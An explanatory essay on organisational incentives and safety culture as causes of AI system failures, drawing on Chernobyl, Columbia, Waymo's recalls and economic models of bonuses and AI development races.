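# Organisational incentives and safety culture as causes of AI system failures

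## What an organisational cause of failure is

An organisational cause of a failure is a decision, incentive, rule or habit of an organisation without which the failure would have been less likely or less severe. Accident investigators have looked for such causes in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight for decades, because a broken part or an operator's slip seldom explains why nobody caught the danger in time. Researchers now look for them in AI systems too, including self-driving cars, software that decides who receives a state benefit, and the general-purpose models of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew of the hazards behind Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger disaster and similar accidents beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept organisations from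 acting on them. They see the same conditions across the information technology industry.

Writers in this tradition use "AI system" broadly, to mean the trained model or software together with the people, procedures and company that build, test and run it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, counts technical artefacts, human agents and institutions as parts of the system, and Kroll and colleagues add review processes and incentives. If the system were only the model, a launch date or a bonus scheme would lie outside it, and every failure would look technical by definition.

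### A fault, a skipped test and a deadline

Suppose a company sells a model that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A faulty update makes the model give low scores to callers who speak very quietly. The company has a two-day test that replays old calls and would probably have exposed the fault. But the sales director has promised a city the update by Monday, and the product manager, whose bonus depends on that date, skips the test. On Tuesday a woman with chest pain calls in a whisper, waits fifty minutes for an ambulance and dies.

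The wrong score is the immediate cause of her death, meaning the technical failure closest to the harm. The skipped test is a contributing factor because it let an existing fault through. The Monday date and the bonus are organisational causes because they explain why the manager skipped the test.

These explanations are compatible. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators gave both a physical and an organisational cause. The physical cause, as the aviation journalist Warwick reported, was a breach in the orbiter's heat protection by foam from the external tank. The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, identified the organisational cause as the disappearance of NASA's internal "checks and balances". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why the board looked beyond the foam. If investigators stop once they "identify the widget that broke"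 and the person nearest to it, they will recommend repairing the widget and retraining or replacing the person, and everyone will think the problem is solved. In the invented case, the company would correct the score and discipline the manager, but the next manager would work for the same bonus.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) sorts the steps between head office and the harm into five levels. In the example, the late ambulance is the occurrence, and skipping the test is an individual action. Having two days' testing left on a Friday evening is a local condition. The test itself is a risk control, and a weak one if a single manager can waive it. The bonus and the way the company sets its dates are organisational influences. The bureau is most concerned with the last two levels, because changes there do the most for future safety.

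It also warns against assuming that a problem at one level always points to a problem at a higher one. Sometimes an individual's action and the local conditions explain an accident adequately. The five levels derive from the work of the psychologist James Reason, whose "Swiss cheese" model holds that an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. Young (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, objects that Reason's distinction between operators' active errors and latent organisational conditions effectively makes human error a factor in 100% of accidents. An organisational explanation therefore needs a test that it could fail, because a finding that fits every accident cannot be used to distinguish between them.

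Official labels do not define an organisational cause of failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, names a "probable cause" and then lists contributing factors, and an organisational failing can appear under either heading. In January 2024 a door plug, a type of panel, blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. According to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the probable cause included Boeing's failure to give factory staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to put the securing bolts back. But when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed the company's failings among the contributing factors.

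### Where "safety culture" comes from

The term "safety culture" first appeared in a report on the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, when a test at the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ended in the destruction of a reactor. Soviet scientists presented their account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that August, and the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote the summary report that introduced the term. The group expanded on it in 1988 but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) finally defined it in full, as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, management is responsible for a framework of policies, resources and clear lines of authority,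 and staff at all levels respond to that framework with their own attitudes and care.

The group expected everyone who read the description to reply, "But this is what we do already". Because attitudes are intangible, the IAEA proposed to judge them by their visible results, such as whether a plant has enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure". It also added a list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. Any later use of the term also needs evidence besides the accident, because a bad safety culture inferred only from an accident does not explain it.

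The 1986 report on Chernobyl shows how an inquiry can stop too soon. It relied on the Soviet account, in which operators and those who authorised the test broke a series of rules in an unlikely coincidence. Two Soviet commissions and many outside analysts then brought out new information. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) kept the report's general conclusions but revised its account of the causes, giving the reactor's design a prominent place. One design flaw was that when an emergency shutdown sent fully withdrawn control rods into the core, they could at first strengthen the reaction in its lower part. The IAEA lists this among the features that had "a primary influence" on the accident.

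The term "safety culture" spread from nuclear power to railways, aviation and roads, and its meaning became less precise. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, says in *What is safety culture?* that there is no universal definition and offers several, the simplest of which is "the way we do things around here". The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), defines safety culture as the individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety.

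Under the IAEA's nuclear definition, safety culture is an achievement, and an organisation that neglects safety lacks it, while under the NTSB's, every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. The NTSB's usage is more convenient for comparing companies, and it leads to a working definition of safety culture as the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals.

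### Pressure, margins and formal safeguards

Safety most often competes with production pressure, the pressure to deliver sooner, more cheaply or on a larger scale. In 1991 the IAEA wrote that plant safety must override, if necessary, "the demands of production or project schedules". Kroll and colleagues list "permanent and relentless rush work" among the preconditions of disaster. But every organisation that makes anything works under some production pressure, usually without anyone coming to harm.

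Whether anyone does depends on the safety margin, the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it causes harm. In the invented company, the replay test is part of this margin, and so is any human dispatcher who rereads low-ranked calls. Dismissing the dispatcher saves a salary at once, and months may pass before a call comes in that only the dispatcher would have caught. A margin is easy to reduce when nobody can see it. At Chernobyl, a computer calculated one important margin, roughly how strongly the control rods were holding back the reaction in the core. But the computer stood about 50 metres from the control console, as the IAEA records, and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

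Many industries try to protect their margins with a safety management system, a formal programme that assigns responsibility for risks, collects reports of problems and checks that someone deals with them. The NTSB describes four components:

- safety policy, which defines methods, processes and organisational structure;
- safety risk management, which determines whether the organisation needs new controls or changes to old ones;
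- safety assurance, which keeps examining whether the controls work and looks for new sources of risk;
- safety promotion, meaning training and communication.

At the emergency-call company, policy would require the replay test before every update, and assurance would require someone other than the manager with the bonus to confirm that the test had been run. Such a programme can have little effect. Boeing had a voluntary programme in the two years before the door plug blew out, but according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, it was inadequate and did not proactively identify and mitigate risks.

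Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a test, launch or operation on safety grounds. The power must be recognised in practice. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first glimmer of a problem, but the board concluded that this did not reflect reality. A year before the accident, an outside task force had found that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a function one of "three keys" to each launch, so that no launch could go ahead without its agreement. After Tempe, Uber's self-driving unit gave its employees the right to ask for a halt, which is weaker than the power to block a launch.

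### The counterfactual test

International aviation rules contain most of a test for whether a deadline was a cause of an accident or just a regrettable fact about the company. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, quotes the rules' definition of contributing factors as actions, omissions, events or conditions whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or the severity of its consequences. A working paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO (2008), quotes a manual with a stronger standard, under which a cause is something whose removal would have prevented the accident or mitigated the damage. Organisational causes rarely meet the requirement of outright prevention. A later launch date, for example, makes a skipped test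 less likely but doesn't guarantee that the test is run.

The weaker standard becomes a usable test if we hold the technology and the engineers' skill fixed. A decision, incentive or habit is then an organisational cause of a failure if a different one would have made the failure less likely or less severe. The difference it would have made to the probability of failure measures how much it mattered.

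The condition about technology and skill separates organisational causes from technical ignorance. In the story, the replay test existed and would probably have caught the fault, so the deadline counts as an organisational cause. If nobody, at this company or elsewhere, knew of a test that would reveal the problem with quiet callers, moving the date by a week would leave *q* equal to *p*. The bonus scheme might still be foolish, but it would not have caused this death, and the remedy would be research.

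Investigators differ over how large the gap should be. In ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributes if, without it, the accident would "probably" not have happened or would probably have been less serious, where "probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more. A factor also counts if, without it, *another contributing factor* would probably not have existed. Suppose a later date would have given a 70% chance that the manager ran the test, and the test, if run, had a 70% chance of exposing the fault in time. Both links meet the 66% threshold, but the chance that a later date would have saved the caller is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The ATSB accepts that the connection to the accident generally weakens as an inquiry moves further from it, but defends the method because its purpose is to find things worth fixing. It tells investigators to stop when the remaining factors are ones that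 no organisation could reasonably address.

In a harder case, from law, two hunters fire at the same moment and each shot alone would have killed the victim. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so on a simple "but for" test neither hunter caused the death. Such cases arise readily in organisations. If the finance director had independently cancelled the replay test to save money, removing the Monday deadline would have changed nothing. One revised test, which the ATSB credits to the legal scholar Richard Wright, counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. By this test, both the deadline and the budget cut are causes. Lawyers have not widely adopted Wright's test, and it leaves some difficulties unsolved. In practice, a company where two pressures push the same way may have to relieve both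 before anything changes.

Nobody can rerun an accident with a different deadline, and the ATSB concedes that its percentages almost always express a judgement, not a measurement. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past failure as more predictable than it was, can distort that judgement. The bias does most damage when people move from identifying a cause to assigning blame. The test for a cause concerns what would have happened, not what the manager should have foreseen on Friday evening. The aviation rules state expressly that identifying a cause does not mean assigning fault.

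### Five explanations

The engineering view is that AI systems fail mainly because nobody yet knows how to build and test them well enough, so the remedy is better methods and more people working on them. The incentive view is that the people who could prevent a failure often have reason not to, because pay, promotion and market share reward delivery. The culture view, which owes much to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, is that failures come from shared habits that let a group come to accept a warning sign as normal. In structural accounts, such as those of Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson, safety depends on whether each level of control, from regulator to operator, keeps the one below it within safe limits. The complexity view, which Charles Perrow made famous, is that the parts of some systems interact so closely and unpredictably that accidents will happen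 even in well-run organisations.

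## The engineering view

An engineer looking at the invented emergency-call company might ask why the replay test took two days. If someone had cut it to twenty minutes, the same manager, with the same bonus, would probably have run it before the Monday deadline.

The counterfactual test for an organisational cause is whether the same technology would have failed under a different deadline. Supporters of the engineering view instead keep the deadline and the bonus fixed and ask what better technology would have changed. Either change could have prevented the same accident, so these supporters can accept that deadlines matter. They claim that learning to build, test and repair AI systems better will prevent more harm than reforming the companies that make them.

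### Why better engineering might be enough

Engineers can identify a technical repair for many faults. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, gives an example. In March 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise traced the crash to a model that had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the back of this one would be. The model had also rejected the correct reading from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. It is clear what Cruise's engineers had to change, even without a theory of the company's management. Uber's engineers likewise repaired their software after the Tempe crash. A software repair also reaches every car in a fleet, whereas human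 drivers have to learn one at a time.

Cummings concludes that automation moves human error from driving the car to writing its software, where it is harder to deal with. Testing is the main defence, and she expects companies to cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulators and industry standards prevent it.

Supporters of the engineering view reply that a company that neglects safety loses customers. Cummings also provides some evidence for this, reporting that opinion in San Francisco turned against self-driving cars because of the number of problems there. A company has the strongest financial reason to prevent harm when its customers suffer the harm and know whom to blame, as passengers do after a crash. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on a stranger. For example, a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus endangers children but gets its passenger to work sooner.

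Cheaper safety methods can reduce conflicts between profit and safety. Suppose a check costs a company *c*, including the cost of delay, and has a probability *p* of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the company *L*. A company that cares only about money runs the check when *pL* is greater than *c*. With a 1% chance of finding a $10 million fault, the check is worth $100,000. If two days' delay costs $150,000, the company skips it. If engineers automate the check and bring its cost down to $5,000, the company runs it, even though its staff are no more conscientious than before. Fines and lawsuits raise *L*, while research can lower *c*, and also raise *p* if it makes the check better at finding faults. However, a company may respond to cheaper safety by running riskier systems, or more of them, so a lower *c* does not guarantee less total harm.

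For the most capable general-purpose models, the argument is that developers do not know how to make them safe. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Its rival OpenAI acknowledged the same year that it had no method for controlling an AI much more intelligent than people. Methods have improved since then, but none guarantees control, and even a company with excellent intentions and no deadline would not know which test to run.

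A company that cannot fix a fault can still decide where to run the system. On 20 April 2026 an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety. But on the day of the incident it had restricted its cars' operation at times and places where they were likely to meet a flooded fast road. A general-purpose model is much harder to restrict in this way, because nobody can mark its dangerous situations on a map. The company can still limit who uses the model and what it can do, or decline to release it.

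### Iterative deployment

OpenAI reasons that no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so some of the knowledge needed for safety comes only from real use. Its policy is therefore "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages, watching how people use them and correcting what goes wrong. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

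OpenAI gave a fuller argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, it made sense to treat even weak models with great caution, as the company did in 2019 when it at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

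The policy depends on faults appearing while the harm is still small, on someone noticing them, and on a correction arriving before the harm spreads. It works well for a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but it offers little protection against a rare failure that does irreversible damage the first time. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious as its systems grew more capable. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports and resigned in 2026, has criticised the policy. Whether a company can follow it safely depends partly on engineering and partly on who decides to stop. Robotaxis provide far better data on this than chatbots do.

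### Waymo's crash record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% fewer, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

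Raw crash figures for human drivers and robotaxis cannot be compared directly because the two report crashes differently. Waymo must report to NHTSA every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while human drivers leave an estimated 32% of injury crashes unreported. Waymo's researchers took police records for the same counties and raised the human injury rate to allow for the unreported crashes. They also weighted it towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. The allowance for unreported crashes is the most debatable step, because it rests on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

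The human benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo defends this as the right way to measure its effect on the roads as they are, but the comparison does not show that its cars drive better than a careful person would. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure does not apply to freeway driving.

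Waymo carried out this analysis of its own product. Its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash data, but an outside check is worth more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, published one in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

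Two teams using different methods got results for injury crashes within a percentage point of each other, which makes it hard to dismiss the record as a product of selective accounting. But the institute had to rely on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale" and that federal data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

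### School buses

The failures that troubled regulators most in 2025 and 2026 mostly did not end in crashes, so crash rates leave them out. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known trouble with school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and send the car past the flashing lights.

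At first, the loop of release, monitoring and correction worked much as its supporters would hope. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the mechanism in October. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. By 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had the fix, and none had hit anyone.

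But the violations continued. Austin's school district counted 19, and its lawyer complained that five had come after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about software updates, according to a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual school bus pick-up and drop-off times, and on 24 November NHTSA asked whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

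At 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account and gives no probable cause. Although the software had flagged its uncertainty, the AI system as a whole, including the remote assistant, failed.

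The January incident passes the test for an organisational cause quite easily. If Waymo had agreed to the district's request, the car would not have been on the road at that hour, and the change required no new technology. The refusal could still have been reasonable. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road every school morning and afternoon could cause more injuries than it prevented, because many of their passengers would travel in human-driven cars. But the refusal rested on a technical judgement that the fix had worked, and that judgement was at best premature. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) records that NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate on 9 November 2026, and that most of the incidents it listed had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. However,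 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

### Construction zones

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or had failed to recognise the zone at all. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found the root causes. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company began installing new software on 16 June and first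 returned to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the incidents had occurred despite the restrictions and corrections made after the May incidents (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November it still had no final fix for closed lanes.

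Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, but a second November recall, over officers' hand signals at intersections, followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that both federal agencies are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. The injury figures for city streets still stand, but a company can have an excellent crash rate while its cars repeatedly use up a road crew's safety margin.

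### Good engineering, good organisation or both?

Waymo faced much the same market as its rivals, but their safety records seem to differ. Uber had the Tempe crash, and Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 and later closed its robotaxi service. Commercial pressure alone therefore seems unable to explain the records, and something about Waymo itself probably made a difference. Crash rates can't be used to measure how much because, as IIHS points out, the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. The pressure may also have been unequal, since Alphabet could afford to wait for its returns.

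Good engineering is part of the explanation. Waymo reports that its cars avoid 96% of the injury crashes with other vehicles that human drivers have at intersections, and a safety committee could not have produced that result by itself. But the engineers worked inside an organisation that looked for near misses, let a safety committee order a repair off schedule, and more than once took cars off certain roads within a day. Without these organisational practices, the engineers' knowledge would have reached the cars later. The crash record is what one would expect from good engineering and good organisation together, and no available comparison separates their effects.

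The freeway failures are more informative because the company's decisions changed while the market stayed the same. In April and May Waymo restricted freeway driving on its own initiative. In the autumn the incidents continued for more than five weeks before the state banned its cars from California freeways, and Waymo announced its nationwide pause after the ban. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", although 13 of its cars had driven into construction zones in the spring.

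Since the ban, Waymo has continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. It could have kept them there longer after the June repair. With the same software and engineers, a specialist would probably have steered away from most of the closed lanes, so the decision to return to freeways without one counts as an organisational cause. Whether it was a bad decision depends on how strong the evidence for the repair looked in June. Waymo's filings list when its committees met and what they ordered, but not what growth targets, if any, the members had to consider, so outsiders cannot tell whether commercial pressure shortened the wait.

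## The incentive view

The product manager at the emergency-call company meant no harm to callers. On the incentive view, the bonus for a Monday launch is enough to explain the skipped test, because rewards that each look sensible on their own can lead well-meaning people to choose speed over testing.

### Rewards for measurable work

It is easy to check whether an update went out on time, but hard to measure how well safety work was done. A tester who finds no faults may have been thorough or lazy, and nobody can count the accidents that careful work prevented. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that when one job contains both kinds of work, a bonus for the measurable kind can make people work harder but also draw their attention away from the rest. One of the paper's examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics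 of such plans expect teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests do not cover.

A simple version of the model shows how. An employee chooses an amount of delivery effort, *e*₁, and an amount of safety effort, *e*₂. Each unit of delivery effort brings a reward of *a*₁, and each unit of safety effort a reward of *a*₂. The employee's own cost, in time and fatigue, is

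*C* = ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *k e*₁*e*₂

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number *k*, here between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks compete for the same attention. When *k* is 0, the tasks do not interfere, and when it is near 1, an hour on one makes an hour on the other almost as tiring as a further hour on the first.

The employee maximises *a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂ − *C*, which means working at each task until the reward for a little more effort equals its cost:

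*a*₁ = *e*₁ + *k e*₂

*a*₂ = *e*₂ + *k e*₁

The first equation gives *e*₁ = *a*₁ − *k e*₂. Substituting this into the second gives *a*₂ = *k a*₁ + (1 − *k*²)*e*₂, and therefore

*e*₂ = (*a*₂ − *k a*₁) / (1 − *k*²)

The reward for delivery has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort, so increasing it reduces that effort. If *k* is 0.5 and the safety reward is 0.6, a delivery reward of 1.0 produces safety effort of 0.13. Raising the delivery reward to 1.2 reduces safety effort to zero, even though the safety reward is unchanged. Delivery effort rises from 0.93 to 1.2, so total effort increases and the employee looks more diligent.

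The company could restore the lost safety effort by raising the safety reward to 0.7, but only if it can measure that effort. If it can't, as Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, the remaining way to encourage the unmeasured task is to weaken the reward for the measured one. They also prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus when the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes and the unmeasured one is essential to the job.

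They also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. An AI company that followed this advice would employ salaried testers with no stake in the launch date. This would keep the testers' attention on testing, but it would not by itself stop a product manager from launching before the tests are finished.

The result depends on *k*. When an automated test also catches the bugs that delay launches, work on either task makes the other easier, and *k* can become negative. If *k* is negative, a bigger delivery bonus increases safety effort.

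### Careers and private risk

Staff who want promotion have incentives even if their company pays no bonuses. Holmström (1999) analyses these career concerns in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. Employers cannot observe a manager's ability directly, so they infer it from results and set future pay accordingly. This gives the manager a reason to improve current results even if current pay is fixed, especially early in a career, when employers know least about the manager's ability. But the manager's reputation may be only weakly related to the company's profit, so career concerns can help or harm the company.

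Safety depends heavily on what employers can see. Everyone soon knows who missed a deadline, but nobody can see that a launch was slightly more dangerous than it should have been, and most such launches turn out well. If hurrying adds one accident in every 500 launches, the other 499 managers who hurried will seem effective because they launched on time.

Career concerns can also make managers too cautious. In Holmström's analysis, a manager who dislikes risk may avoid projects that would reveal how capable they are, and prefer ones whose failure they could blame on outside causes. Such a manager might refuse a dangerous launch, but might also avoid a test that could expose the team's own mistake.

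Even a manager with perfect information would bear too little of the risk. Suppose hurrying a launch raises the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points. The expected cost to the company is 0.002 × $1 billion, or $2 million. If the loss happens, there is a 50% chance that the company blames the manager, who would then lose $2 million in pay and prospects. The manager's own expected cost is 0.002 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $2,000. With a $50,000 bonus for launching on time, the manager gains $48,000 on average by hurrying, but the company should wait unless the earlier launch is worth more than $2 million to it.

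Harsher punishment does little to close the gap. The manager would have to risk losing $50 million, or $25 million if blame were certain, for the expected penalty to match the bonus. Few employees have that much to lose. Fear of ruin could make the penalty count for more than its average cost, but it would have to count for 25 times as much. Managers can respond to these incentives without consciously doing the sum, because the bonus arrives next month and the accident will probably never happen.

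A company's interests can differ from the public's in the same way that a manager's can differ from the company's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that pays for only part of the harm its AI system causes and keeps only part of the benefit, since customers gain more than they pay. Without competitors, the company launches at the right time for society if the two shares are equal. If it pays for a tenth of the harm but keeps a quarter of the benefit, it will tend to launch too early.

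### Races between companies

Competition adds a reason to hurry that a company's owners cannot remove by themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of this pressure in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins.

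The winner's safety level is its probability of success, so a winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, and winning is worth more when enmity is high. It also makes a win by that team more dangerous, but with *n* equal teams, each wins only one time in *n*. The two effects balance when safety equals μ / (enmity × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and face the danger it has added.

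The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race almost always increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The researchers were more surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. A leading team that can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead, so the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'.

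Later models have changed the result on information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they discover that they are close. Overall, the race is less dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except where a small lead nearly settles who wins.

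*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed over time instead of choosing it once. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and one becomes possible when the more capable firm moves ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk they may either race or restrain themselves, and when the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Knowledge of a rival's progress was harmful in the 2013 model, but it is useful here because firms have time to react to it.

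Fudenberg and Koh's model also bears on the engineering view, because in it better safety research helps without removing the reason to race. Faster progress in safety makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. But if the risk rises in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

The result on the number of competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*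 that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effects of two reasons to hurry, the prize for winning and the sharing of harm. In Gan's scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If they keep racing but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance is still 53.6%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially.

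Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and assumes many of the other inputs, so these percentages are not forecasts. On Gan's averaged measure, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule in the main scenario, but less than half if the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

Competition can also make companies delay a launch. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms with similar technology may each wait in the hope that the other will launch first and reveal the faults. This is most likely when their own testing reveals little. The economists suggest that their framework also applies to self-driving cars.

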